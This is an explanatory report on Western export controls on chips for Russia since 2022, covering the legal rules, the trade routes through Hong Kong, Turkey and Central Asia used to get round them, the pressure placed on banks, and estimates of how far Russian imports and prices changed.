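# Export controls on chips for Russia since 2022 and how they were evaded

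## What was banned, and how do the bans reach chips made outside the countries that imposed them?

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a group of governments led by the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan has banned the sale of semiconductors and many other electronic goods to Russia. These bans are export controls, which are legal rules that either forbid the sale or transfer of certain goods to particular countries or buyers, or for particular uses, or require a government licence for it. They mainly target the Russian arms industry, which uses foreign chips in its missiles and drones. Chips still reach Russia, in smaller amounts and often at higher prices, mostly through China and Hong Kong and partly through Turkey, Central Asia and other places.

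One difficulty is that a government can forbid its own companies to ship a chip to Moscow but has much less legal power over a trader in Hong Kong who bought the same chip lawfully and wants to resell it there. Much of the law written since 2022 is meant to increase that power.

### What Russia bought, and why it could not make its own

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so economists reconstruct its imports from the exports its partners report. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) used this method in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, for the KSE Institute in Kyiv, and found that before the controls Russia bought more than half of its most war-critical goods from the coalition countries that later imposed them. Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland shipped the most. China supplied about 25 to 30%. The coalition supplied the overwhelming majority of computer-controlled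 machine tools, which cut metal parts to high precision. These figures show where a shipment came from, which for chips is often not where they were made. A chip shipped to Moscow from a German warehouse may well have been made in Taiwan or Malaysia.

Russia had its own chip industry, the remnant of a Soviet one centred on Zelenograd, outside Moscow. Its main manufacturer, Mikron, could produce circuits down to about 90 nanometres, which the world's leading factories reached around 2004. Russia's more modern processors, the Elbrus and Baikal lines, were designed in Russia but made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which stopped making them after the invasion. Russia could not quickly build a better factory, because the machines for it come largely from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

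Old factories would struggle to supply the chips for Russian weapons, even though much of what a missile needs is not advanced. Foreign manufacturers sell many thousands of distinct parts, and Russian engineers had designed their weapons around particular ones. Replacing a part can mean redesigning the circuit board and rewriting the software that runs on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Department of Commerce that writes and enforces export controls. Its *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) describes the chips and radio modules of greatest concern as goods with extensive commercial uses that have also been found in Russian missiles and drones.

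### From the controls of 2014 to those of 2022

Western governments had already restricted exports to Russia after it annexed Crimea. The EU did so through Regulation 833/2014, adopted on 31 July 2014, which later rounds of trade sanctions have amended. It covered arms, some oil equipment and dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with recognised military applications, but it banned dual-use goods only when the buyer or the use was military. American controls made a similar distinction. A civilian firm in Moscow could still buy dual-use components under licence, and an ordinary microcontroller (the small processor that runs a washing machine or a car window) did not count as a dual-use good.

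In 2022 the governments dropped both limits, extending the bans to every buyer in Russia and to everyday electronics. The EU's control text, as reproduced by the Czech Customs Administration (2025), covers any microprocessor or microcontroller with a clock frequency above 25 megahertz, a speed that desktop computers passed around 1990.

| Government | Date | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 February 2022 | New licence requirements in the Export Administration Regulations, with a policy of refusal |
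| EU | 25 February 2022 | Regulation 2022/328, amending Regulation 833/2014 |
| United Kingdom | 1 March 2022 | Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 3) Regulations 2022 |
| Japan | 18 March 2022 | Amended Export Trade Control Order |
| South Korea | Announced 28 February, in force late March 2022 | Amended public notice on trade in strategic items |
| Taiwan | Announced 25 February, list published 6 April 2022 | List of strategic high-tech commodities under the Foreign Trade Act |

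South Korea and Taiwan matter a great deal for chips, and their controls started out narrower than the other countries'. Risinger and Hilgenstock note that both continued to report meaningful exports of war-critical goods to Russia until early 2023. Both governments lengthened their lists of controlled goods early that year.

### The foreign direct product rule

Every government in the table can control exports from its own territory. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if they never enter the country. It used a version of this rule against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020, and BIS included one for Russia in its rule of 24 February 2022.

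The US foreign direct product rule applies American law to items made abroad if they meet two tests. First, the item must be the direct result of certain controlled American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is. Nearly every modern chip factory runs on some American machines and design software, so most chips pass this test whoever designed them. Second, someone in the supply chain must know, or have good reason to know, that the item is going to Russia.

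For example, a company in Texas might design a microcontroller that a factory in Taiwan makes and a distributor in Hong Kong sells to a buyer in Moscow. The design is American technology, which the company may lawfully send to Taiwan, and the chips made from it meet the product test. An ordinary microcontroller needs no American licence for Hong Kong, so the sale to the distributor is legal for everyone involved if the seller has no sign of a Russian customer. When the distributor accepts the order from Moscow, the second test is met too. American law then requires a licence for the re-export, meaning the onward sale of goods first imported from elsewhere, and BIS will almost certainly refuse it.

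Hong Kong law contains no such requirement. Its government enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries, so the distributor breaks an American rule without breaking local law. American officials cannot search the warehouse or hold the parcel, but they can punish the distributor afterwards. BIS can put it on the Entity List, which cuts it off from goods under American export controls, the Treasury can freeze its assets, and prosecutors can charge its owners if they ever come within reach of American authorities.

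*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1494* (2025) states that the EU's measures "do not have extra-territorial effect" and do not bind companies incorporated outside the EU. An EU exporter who knowingly routes goods to Russia through Hong Kong breaks EU law, because the ban covers indirect exports, but an independent Hong Kong firm that resells goods from the EU to Russia does not.

| Step | United States | Taiwan | EU | Hong Kong |
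|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design in Texas | Full reach | None | None | None |
| Manufacture in Taiwan | Over the chip, if it is bound for Russia | Full reach | None | None |
| Sale to Hong Kong | Over the chip, if the seller knows of a Russian buyer | Full reach until the goods leave | None, unless an EU firm takes part | Full power, no ban to apply |
| Resale to Moscow | A ban in law, punishable only afterwards | Practically none | None, unless an EU firm takes part | Full power, no ban to apply |

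BIS largely waived the rule for shipments from countries that adopted substantially similar controls. That gave allies a reason to adopt them, since their companies would otherwise have had to apply for US licences. The rule therefore mainly affects traders in countries that declined to do so, where the United States has the least help enforcing it.

### The common list and its customs codes

Because customs services cannot examine every electronic part that crosses a border, BIS worked with the EU, Japan and the UK to list the 50 types of goods that Russia most needs for weapons. This Common High Priority (CHP) list warns manufacturers, freight companies and banks which goods are most likely to be diverted, meaning delivered to a forbidden destination after a sale that looked lawful. The list is not itself a ban. Each government sets its bans in its own regulations, which cover far more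 than these 50 types.

| Tier | Codes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits, which Russia cannot adequately make and few companies supply |
| 2 | 5 | Network and radio-navigation equipment, some capacitors and other electrical parts |
| 3.A | 16 | Further electronics, such as diodes, transistors, connectors, cameras and computer processing units |
| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, optical sights, navigation instruments, parts for aircraft and drones |
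| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing chips and circuit boards |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts |

Each entry is an HS code, one of the international customs numbers that classify traded goods. Tier 1 consists of 8542.31 (processors and controllers), 8542.32 (memories), 8542.33 (amplifiers) and 8542.39 (other integrated circuits). The governments chose these codes because customs officers everywhere know them, but a single code can cover very different goods. Code 8542.31 includes both controllers that cost a dollar or two and processors that cost thousands, so a customs record listing only the code and quantity doesn't show which were shipped. BIS notes that the 50 codes include simple goods under the catch-all American label EAR99 as well as sensitive ones, such as the advanced AI chips in category 3A090. In 2023 BIS extended the foreign direct product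 rule for Russia to goods identified by HS code alone, so the rule covers even the simplest chips under these codes.

The list does not name AI servers. The nearest entry is 8471.50, for the processing units of computers, in Tier 3.A. Another possible code is 8471.80, for certain other computer units, in Tier 4.A. A machine that customs officials class as a complete computer or system, under 8471.41 or 8471.49, is not on the list, because the entry for 8471.50 excludes those two codes and neither has its own entry. AI servers are still not legal to send to Russia, because American regulations control them whatever their customs code. The choice of codes suggests that the governments had guided weapons in mind, and it limits what trade statistics based on the list can show about AI hardware.

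### Tools added since 2023

The later measures target the re-export of chips from Hong Kong. Under one EU rule, adopted in December 2023 and applied from March 2024, exporters selling common high-priority (CHP) goods to buyers outside a group of partner countries must include a ban on re-export to Russia in the contract. This gives the exporter a claim against a distributor who breaks the ban, but it gives EU authorities no power over the distributor, and the contract does not bind customers further down the chain.

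Exporters who cut off a suspicious customer also risked being sued for it. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), part of the 20th sanctions package of 23 April 2026, bars such claims from third-country firms that supply prohibited goods to Russia. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026), part of the 21st package, lets EU companies recover their losses in European courts if those firms sue them abroad.

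Since July 2025, national authorities have been able to require an exporter to obtain prior authorisation for a shipment of controlled technology, whatever its declared destination, if they have sufficient reason to suspect that it will end up in Russia. Each member state decides whether to use this power.

The United States then targeted the banks that handled payments. Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023, authorised secondary sanctions, meaning penalties on firms or banks in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party. The Treasury could freeze a foreign bank's assets, or restrict its access to the American financial system, if the bank had handled significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. This applied even if no American person, product or dollar was involved. In the example, the order puts the Hong Kong distributor's bank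 at risk, and a bank has far more to lose than a small trading company. Banks had to turn the order into guidance their staff could apply. HSBC's *Critical Goods List* (2024), for example, merges the CHP list with the critical items that the Treasury named under the order, including explosives such as nitrocellulose.

The EU's most drastic power is to stop exports of particular goods to an entire country. It dates from the 11th package of June 2023 and applies to countries at "continuing and particularly high risk of being used for circumvention", in the wording quoted by the campaign group Freedom for Eurasia. According to *The EU's 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia*, a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the EU first used this power in its April 2026 package, against Kyrgyzstan. As grounds, the Council cited trade figures for the first ten months of 2025, when Kyrgyz imports of CHP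 goods from the EU were almost 800% above their pre-war level and Kyrgyz exports of such goods to Russia were 1,200% above theirs. It also said that repeated requests to the Kyrgyz authorities had not produced sufficient controls.

The measure covers only two customs codes, 8457.10 for metalworking centres and 8517.62 for network equipment. Neither code covers chips, and the measure leaves out all four Tier 1 codes. It also binds only EU exporters, so a Kyrgyz trader can still buy the same kinds of goods from China.

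The recitals of the 21st package, adopted on 23 July 2026, do not extend this power to any other country. Like most earlier packages, this one relied on naming individual firms. It placed 51 more entities under tighter export restrictions. Of these, 27 are outside Russia, including 14 in China (four of them in Hong Kong), according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia*. In October the EU added about 1,600 people and organisations to its sanctions list, more than half of them tied to ballistic missile production, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026).

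UK Defence Journal's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan but China question remains unanswered* reported that experts at a briefing of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, acknowledged that whether the EU would ever use the country-wide power against China was the harder question. EU member states must adopt such measures unanimously, and a ban on chip exports to China would affect far more civilian trade than a ban on machine tools for Kyrgyzstan. When the Commission proposed its next sanctions package on 23 November 2026, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that third countries helping Russia could also face sanctions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brussels unveils 22nd Russia sanctions package draft* (2026).

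## How did restricted chips still reach Russia, and what closed some of the routes?

A restricted chip usually passes through several companies on its way to Russia, and the first ones often don't know where it will end up. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions policy, describes "a chain of three or four intermediaries" in third countries, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian Geran-4 drone* (2026).

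### From the manufacturer to the Russian importer

Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn documented one such chain. On 31 October 2023 American agents arrested Nikolay Goltsev and Kristina Puzyreva, a married couple from Montreal, and Salimdzhon Nasriddinov of Brooklyn. Goltsev took orders for electronic parts from Russian buyers and wrote to American manufacturers and distributors under false names. Two Brooklyn companies, SH Brands and SN Electronics, bought the parts and shipped them to firms in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which sent them on to Russia. Prosecutors valued the shipments at more than $7 million. Goltsev and Puzyreva pleaded guilty and received prison sentences of 40 and 24 months.

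The manufacturers and distributors saw an order from New York, and a sale inside the United States needs no export licence. The Brooklyn companies knew who the real customer was and broke American law when they shipped the parts abroad. The foreign firms also knew, but what they did was mostly legal in their own countries.

| Party | What it usually knows | Law it may break |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its direct buyer | None, unless it ignores warning signs |
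| Distributor | Its customer and the use the customer declares | None, unless it ignores warning signs |
| Trading company | The next buyer, and sometimes the Russian order | American re-export rules, if it knows of the Russian order |
| Exporter in a third country | The Russian importer | American re-export rules, but seldom local law |
| Russian importer | The order, and often the maker of the part | No Russian law |

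Goltsev's group was easier to catch than most because its buying companies were in New York. Many supply chains operate entirely outside the United States. A distributor lawfully sells a batch of chips to a trader in Shenzhen or Hong Kong, who resells it to a second trader, who supplies the Russian customer. Investigators usually lose track of the chips at the first resale, because from then on no company has to report its customers to a government in the export-control coalition.

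### Mainland China and Hong Kong

Chinese companies sell Russia their own products and also pass on products made elsewhere. China exported more than $300 million a month in high-priority goods to Russia in 2024, according to Chinese customs figures cited in *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (Ayres and Tsering, 2025), a staff paper for a commission of the US Congress. Much of this trade is in ordinary Chinese-made goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that by 2023 China had replaced nearly all of the coalition's supply of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another.

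With chips, by contrast, Hong Kong took over the coalition's volumes, both in processors and controllers (8542.31) and in "other" integrated circuits (8542.39). Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that most of these chips are still coalition products arriving by a longer route. Trade totals cannot confirm or rule this out, because China buys so much from the coalition that the part resold to Russia would not show up in them.

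Ayres and Tsering call China the "decisive enabler" of sanctions evasion. The Chinese government rejects that description. It opposes sanctions that the UN Security Council has not approved, regards its trade with Russia as normal, and says it supplies weapons to neither side in the war and controls its exports of dual-use goods.

Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, said in October 2022 that sanctions imposed by individual governments have no legal basis in the city. For *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2025), the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch searched Russian customs records from January 2024 to February 2025 and found 55 Hong Kong companies that had together supplied at least $55 million worth of Western goods on the CHP list. The true figure is probably higher, because the Russian records available for the years after 2023 are incomplete.

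Chips made up only a small part of that sum. Taiwanese network equipment alone accounted for more than $23 million, while Taiwanese circuits under customs code 8542.39 came to about $1.1 million. But the shipments also included microchips from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, two American makers whose parts often turn up in Russian weapons.

Of the 55 companies, 38% were founded after the invasion, and eight were founded by Russian citizens. Some had share capital of between 1 and 100 Hong Kong dollars and shared an address with other suppliers. These details don't prove wrongdoing, but together they suggest shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Blacklists may lag behind because a founder can register a new company in Hong Kong within 48 hours. When StateWatch checked, 90% of the suppliers founded in 2023 and all of those founded in 2024 were still free of sanctions.

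Ayres and Tsering report that BIS tried to solve this problem in June 2024 by adding whole Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List. The restrictions apply to a new company at a listed address from the day it registers, though its owners can register somewhere else.

### Turkey and the United Arab Emirates

After the invasion, Turkey's exports of high-priority goods to Russia rose to about four times the expected level, according to *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026). The paper estimated this by comparing exports of sanctioned goods with exports of other goods, and sales to Russia with sales to other countries, from 2019 to 2024. EU exports of the same high-priority goods to Turkey did not increase significantly. The extra goods may have been made in Turkey, or may have come from China or elsewhere in Asia.

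Evidence on the UAE is thinner because the country does not publish trade figures by product. An earlier KSE investigation, which Risinger and Hilgenstock cite, put the UAE's share of Russia's CHP imports at about 5% in 2023. The Hong Kong and UAE routes also overlap. StateWatch found that one Hong Kong company had supplied more than $20 million of network equipment made by Nvidia's subsidiary Mellanox through a sanctioned logistics firm in the UAE.

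Turkey has not joined the sanctions, but its government says it will not let companies use the country to evade them. In March 2023 it stopped the transit of sanctioned goods to Russia. The UAE applies UN sanctions and says it polices sensitive exports under its own laws.

### Central Asia, Armenia and the goods that never arrived

Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia belong to a customs union with Russia, the Eurasian Economic Union, so goods can move between them with few checks. European lorries bound for Central Asia have also long driven across Russia, and some of their cargo seems to have stayed there. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025) call this trade "lost in transit" in *The Eurasian Roundabout*.

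They detected it with mirror statistics, which compare what one country reports as exports with what its partner reports as imports. Suppose that the figures for EU trade with Kyrgyzstan look like this:

| | Before the sanctions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exports the EU reports | $100 million | $300 million |
| Imports Kyrgyzstan reports | $100 million | $200 million |
| Imports divided by exports | 1.00 | 0.67 |
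| Missing goods | None | $100 million |

EU exports to Kyrgyzstan have risen by $200 million, but half of the increase is missing from Kyrgyz import figures. The two sets of figures rarely match even in honest trade, because import figures include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. The evidence of evasion is therefore a sudden change in the ratio between them when the controls took effect, for the goods they cover.

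*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method. It uses monthly exports from the EU and UK between 2017 and 2023, divided into thousands of customs codes, and makes three comparisons at once: the three countries against the rest of the world, the months after the sanctions against those before, and sanctioned goods against other goods. A boom in the Kyrgyz economy would raise imports of all goods, and a worldwide rise in demand for printers would raise printer exports everywhere. Neither would cause a jump specifically in exports of sanctioned goods to these three countries after March 2022.

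Those exports rose by roughly 25 to 45% more than exports of other goods, and the new routes took two to four months to appear. The economists made the mirror comparison with annual figures, using the logarithm of the ratio, which is zero when the two sides' figures match. The logarithm stayed near zero from 2017 to 2021, then fell by more than 0.4 in 2022, about as much as in the example above (the natural logarithm of 0.67 is about -0.40). The fall was steeper for sanctioned goods than for others. More than $2 billion of goods went missing in each of 2022 and 2023, about half of the additional exports to the three countries. The economists found no such gap in the EU's trade with India, which has no land border with the customs union.

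Diversion to Russia seems to fit the timing, the goods and the countries better than any other explanation, although a missing import record does not prove that a particular parcel stayed there. The additional Western exports in 2022 equalled 8 to 11% of GDP in Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, but they replaced less than 10% of the sanctioned goods that Russia no longer bought directly from the EU and UK. The share was much higher for some products. For portable computers, the extra exports to the three countries exceeded the drop in direct sales to Russia.

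In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. Losses of those goods then fell relative to losses of other goods, but did not stop. Chupilkin and colleagues conclude that the ban made this kind of trade costlier or riskier.

Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that coalition countries had rerouted their former Russian trade in CHP goods through the customs union on a large scale. This is consistent with an offset of less than 10%, which is hardly large-scale diversion. Where rerouting did seem to happen, the goods usually went to Kazakhstan, and much of the increase was in network equipment from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. The studies also differ in scope, since Risinger and Hilgenstock cover 50 types of goods, while Chupilkin and colleagues counted more than 2,000 sanctioned codes, including cars, ski suits and porcelain. The two studies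 mostly agree that this route was real but could not replace what Russia had lost.

Ito also concluded that Russia had mostly found new suppliers, with a smaller amount of European goods arriving through other countries. He found that when a country's purchases of a product from the EU rose by 1%, its sales of that product to Russia typically rose by only 0.02 to 0.03%.

These low estimates are less reassuring for chips, because Ito, like Chupilkin and colleagues, starts from exports that European countries report. Those figures leave out, for example, an American microcontroller packaged in Malaysia and sold from a Hong Kong warehouse. In *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues instead tracked trademarks in Russian import records. They estimated that sales of Western-branded goods by intermediaries in neutral countries offset about 20% of the lost Western trade.

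The Central Asian route remains open. A Washington research group recorded increases in 2025 in some CHP goods sent to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, according to The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade*. The steep Kyrgyz increases that led the EU to act in April 2026 started from a very low base, so they are consistent with the route playing a modest overall role.

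Kazakhstan regularly says it opposes the use of its territory for evasion, but the analysis site Ridl points out that it has no customs controls on its Russian border to prevent this. Kyrgyz officials deny that their government takes part in evasion and have objected to Western sanctions on the country's banks. Re-exports made up as much as 80% of the goods Armenia sent to Russia, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Trade with Former Soviet Republics Rising as Kremlin Influence Declines*. Armenia introduced permits for exports of some electronics in 2023, and its government says it will keep trading with Russia but doesn't want to be sanctioned.

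### Pressure on banks

The sharpest reversal on record happened in India. In 2023 the country exported about $1 million to $10 million a month of Tier 3.A goods to Russia, a group that includes electronic components, cameras and the processing units of computers. Risinger and Hilgenstock traced what followed:

| Month in 2024 | Tier 3.A exports from India to Russia |
|---|---|
| June | $69 million |
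| August | $137 million |
| September | $7 million |

In July the US deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly warned the Indian Banks' Association in a letter that banks handling payments for sensitive goods bound for Russia risked secondary sanctions under a December 2023 executive order. Two months later the trade had fallen by 95% from its August peak.

Exports nearly doubled between June and August, so the letter did not work at once. Buyers may have already paid for the August shipments, or hurried to finish before the banks acted. Risinger and Hilgenstock think the episode shows the power of the American threat, but they also give some weight to efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade. The end of a few large orders could also cause a similar drop in monthly figures. Still, a fall of $130 million in one month, soon after a warning to the institutions that handled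 the payments, is strong circumstantial evidence that the warning worked. India does not recognise sanctions imposed outside the UN and says its own controls on strategic goods are robust.

In 2024 Hong Kong's largest banks also began refusing payments from Russia, after US Treasury officials visited the city and warned that banks could lose access to the American market, according to StateWatch. Between January and May that year, transshipments of CHP goods fell 28% through Hong Kong and 19% through mainland China, according to US Commerce Department figures reported by The Japan Times. The declines began before BIS listed the Hong Kong addresses in June, so the pressure on banks is a more likely cause than the listing.

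Chupilkin and colleagues also found that the surge in sanctioned exports to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia was much weaker for goods usually sold with a letter of credit than for goods that rarely need one. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the exporter, and the banks on both sides must check the customers first.

A model in *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) helps explain why banks would matter so much. It divides the world into the sanctioning coalition, Russia and everyone else, and lets firms in the third group buy banned goods and resell them to Russia at an extra cost. For example, a trader who pays $10 for a chip and $4 to route it to Russia won't sell it there if buyers will pay only $13. If a wider ban makes the chip scarcer in Russia and raises the price to $16, the trader can sell it for a $2 profit. If the threat of secondary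 sanctions then raises the routing cost to $7, the trader would lose $1 on the sale and stops selling.

Funke and Wende simulated a ban on the 19.1% of product codes that are on both the American and EU lists, and a wider ban on the 44% that are on either. Resellers passed on 67.7% of banned product varieties to Russia under the narrower ban and 76.2% under the wider one. The wider ban still did more damage, increasing Russia's long-run GDP loss from about 0.6% to 1.5%. In the simulations, secondary sanctions worked best when they raised costs most for high-technology goods. A uniform cost increase drove out the weakest resellers but left average prices about the same.

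These percentages come from a simulation and count varieties of goods rather than their value, so they can't be compared with the trade estimates above. The model's more useful result is that each new ban makes evasion more profitable unless something also raises the reseller's costs.

Pressure on banks also has limits, because the threat of US secondary sanctions has little effect on a bank that does no business in dollars. Ayres and Tsering note that large Chinese banks generally comply when the threat is credible, but that China also has smaller institutions and payment channels largely separate from the dollar system.

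### Fines, prosecutions and what chipmakers can police

American penalties for exports to Russia have been modest since 2025. According to YAC News, the law firm Gibson Dunn counted six BIS penalties against companies for such exports between January 2025 and early November 2026, totaling $5.6 million. Two also involved China. Over the same period, BIS fined the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million and the design-software company Cadence $95 million, both for exports to China. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau's penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025, but little of that increase can have come from Russia cases.

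American pressure eased in other ways. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded KleptoCapture, the task force that had pursued Russia sanctions and export cases. BIS then went more than a year without adding any company to the Entity List, until it listed seven on 25 November 2026 for allegedly diverting advanced computing chips.

In Europe, national authorities and courts handle violations. In 2025 the British tax and customs authority, HMRC, announced a settlement of about £1.16 million with an unnamed exporter for breaching the Russia sanctions. That July, a Rotterdam court sentenced a former engineer at the chip companies ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing chip-making information to Russia.

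Chips are still reaching Russia quickly. A Geran-4 attack drone that Ukrainian forces shot down near Kyiv on 12 August 2026 contained timing chips with markings consistent with the American maker CTS. Some were dated March 2026, so they had gone from factory to battlefield in about five months. A microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, dated February 2026, had markings showing that it was assembled and tested in Malaysia.

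STMicroelectronics responded that it no longer operates in Russia and runs a worldwide trade compliance programme, but did not address the part. Vishay, an American company whose diode was in the same drone, said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022 and works to prevent illegal exports. It did not explain how the diode got into the drone.

Both companies may well be telling the truth, since stopping their own shipments does not stop traders from reselling their chips. Manufacturers can also screen customers, demand sales records from distributors and cut off any distributor whose goods keep turning up in Russia. The date code on a recovered chip can help them narrow down its batch and first buyer. But once a trader resells the batch, the manufacturer has no contract with the new owner and no right to see its books. Vlasiuk wants governments to prosecute the intermediaries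 and hold manufacturers responsible for their end users, which would give chipmakers a reason to track their products beyond the first sale.

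## How much did the controls reduce Russia's supply, and at what price?

Judging by its suppliers' customs figures, Russia now imports less than half as much of the war-critical goods on the CHP list as before the invasion. But according to Russian customs records, by the end of 2023 Russia was spending about twice as much on imported chips, the top tier of that list, as in 2021. Both sources have gaps, and much of the disagreement about the controls arises because analysts used different ones.

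### Two incomplete records

Most economists estimate Russia's imports from the exports its trading partners report, but these totals are too low because some partners' data are missing or incomplete. The partners that report by product supply about 97 to 98% of Russia's total imports, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock, but the missing ones, such as the UAE, matter more for evasion than their share of imports suggests. When the first edition of the KSE tracker appeared in early 2026, Kazakhstan's figures stopped in February 2024 and Vietnam's in December 2023. Countries under pressure to cut sensitive trade with Russia also have a reason to obscure it. A comparison with individual Russian customs declarations suggested that partners underreport CHP exports, since the gap was larger than freight and insurance costs could explain. China and Hong Kong were two important sources of that gap.

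The Russian customs records, which researchers get through unofficial channels, list each shipment's sender, buyer, weight and declared value, and often the brand. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) compared the records with official Russian statistics and trading partners' data and found that the totals matched well through 2023. The records omit part of the trade with Russia's customs union partners, such as Kazakhstan and Belarus. They are also incomplete after 2023, so a fall in recorded trade from 2024 onwards may partly reflect missing records. Declared prices include middlemen's markups, so recorded spending can rise while the number of chips stays the same.

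### The fall in high-priority goods

In the partner data, Russia's CHP imports dropped to well under half their pre-war average right after the invasion. Chinese sales recovered by late 2022, but the total has never returned to its pre-war level, even though Russian arms factories were expanding and needed more of these goods. Direct sales from the coalition countries almost disappeared. Ito estimates that the EU's embargo cut its exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93%.

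China now accounts for about 75% of reported CHP exports to Russia. That share has risen partly because other suppliers left. In parts for radar, transmission and display equipment, China's share rose from 39% before the war to 81% in 2025, while the value of its sales fell by more than half, which implies that total sales from all suppliers fell by more than three quarters.

Imports fell much less in some tiers than overall, but only those of computer-controlled machine tools (Tier 4.B) are higher than before the controls. Imports of bearings, optics and similar parts (Tier 3.B) probably declined little, because Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand replaced the Western suppliers. Malaysia's sales, however, peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025.

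Studies of longer lists of goods find smaller losses. Egorov and colleagues covered about 6,000 product codes up to the end of 2023. They found that imports of a product from countries that had banned it fell by 62% compared with trade that no one had banned. When supplies from all other countries were included, imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% compared with other products. Ito found that sellers in China, India, Turkey and the Caspian countries replaced about half of the EU's lost sales of sanctioned goods in 2022, and almost all of the further drop in 2023. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced two thirds of "strategic" products. That is a share of products, not of spending, so the remaining third could include the goods Russia spent the most on.

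### Chips

Before the war, Russia bought most of its Tier 1 chips from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. Those purchases jumped to $63 million in December 2021, which looks like stockpiling. Hong Kong has since become the largest supplier, but Risinger and Hilgenstock say its reported sales hardly make up for even the lost Dutch sales.

Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, compared the two kinds of data for the same four Tier 1 codes:

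| Tier 1 chips, per month | Exports reported by partners | Russian customs records |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | $80 million to $100 million | $50 million to $150 million |
| Highest month | Over $160 million (December 2021) | Almost $300 million (December 2022) |
| 2023 | A third to a half of the pre-war level | About $200 million by mid-year, close to $300 million in December |

Freight charges could not produce a gap this wide. An exporter in Hong Kong who fears American sanctions has good reason to hide the destination, while a Russian importer breaks no Russian law by declaring the chips. The Russian records are therefore probably better evidence of whether the chips arrived, at least through 2023. They are also consistent with Egorov and colleagues' finding that total semiconductor imports eventually reached about twice their 2021 value.

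Kossek and Stewart found, however, that the net weight of the imported chips fell slightly compared with the pre-war trend, so Russia was paying far more per kilogram. Miller's *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia* also concluded from customs data that Russia was paying nearly twice as much for chips as before the war. A kilogram of computer processors costs much more than a kilogram of simple controllers, so a change in what Russia ordered could account for some of the increase in price per kilogram.

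These figures help explain why articles from 2024 are so much gloomier than the KSE tracker. *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (Feldstein and Brauer, March 2024) said that supplies of transistors and microprocessors had fallen steeply in 2022 and then "rebounded to prewar levels". The Russian records support this claim for chips in 2023. The KSE total, by contrast, covers 50 types of goods, runs into 2025 and depends on figures from trading partners that under-report.

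Miller also wrote that over 80% of the chips Russia had bought since the start of the war came directly from China. KSE's figure of 75% is similar but covers all CHP goods, many of which are Chinese-made, while most of the chips were not. Chinese companies made less than 10% of the Tier 1 chips in the records Kossek and Stewart examined. Four American companies (Intel, Analog Devices, AMD and Texas Instruments) accounted for 60.6% in 2022. Their share fell to 40.5% in 2023, when more declarations left out the brand.

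Supplies may have shrunk again after that. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, found that the value of Russia's imports of processors and controllers was lower in 2024 than in 2021 in both Russian and trading partners' data. A decline in 2024 would fit the pressure on banks that year, but the Russian records also become patchy then. Most likely, chip imports collapsed in spring 2022, returned to nearly their old quantity within a year at about twice the cost, and then fell by an amount that nobody can measure well.

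### What Russia pays

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that sanctioned goods became more expensive for Russia even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. The median price of sanctioned goods that China sold to Russia rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, according to the Fortune article *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025).

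The comparison figure is 9%, but press accounts disagree about what it measures. Ma describes it as the price increase on sanctioned goods that Russia bought from other countries. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* describes it as the increase on similar goods sold to countries other than Russia. Ukrinform's version seems more likely, because the same research found that the prices Turkey charged Russia for sanctioned goods had risen 25 to 55% compared with its other exports.

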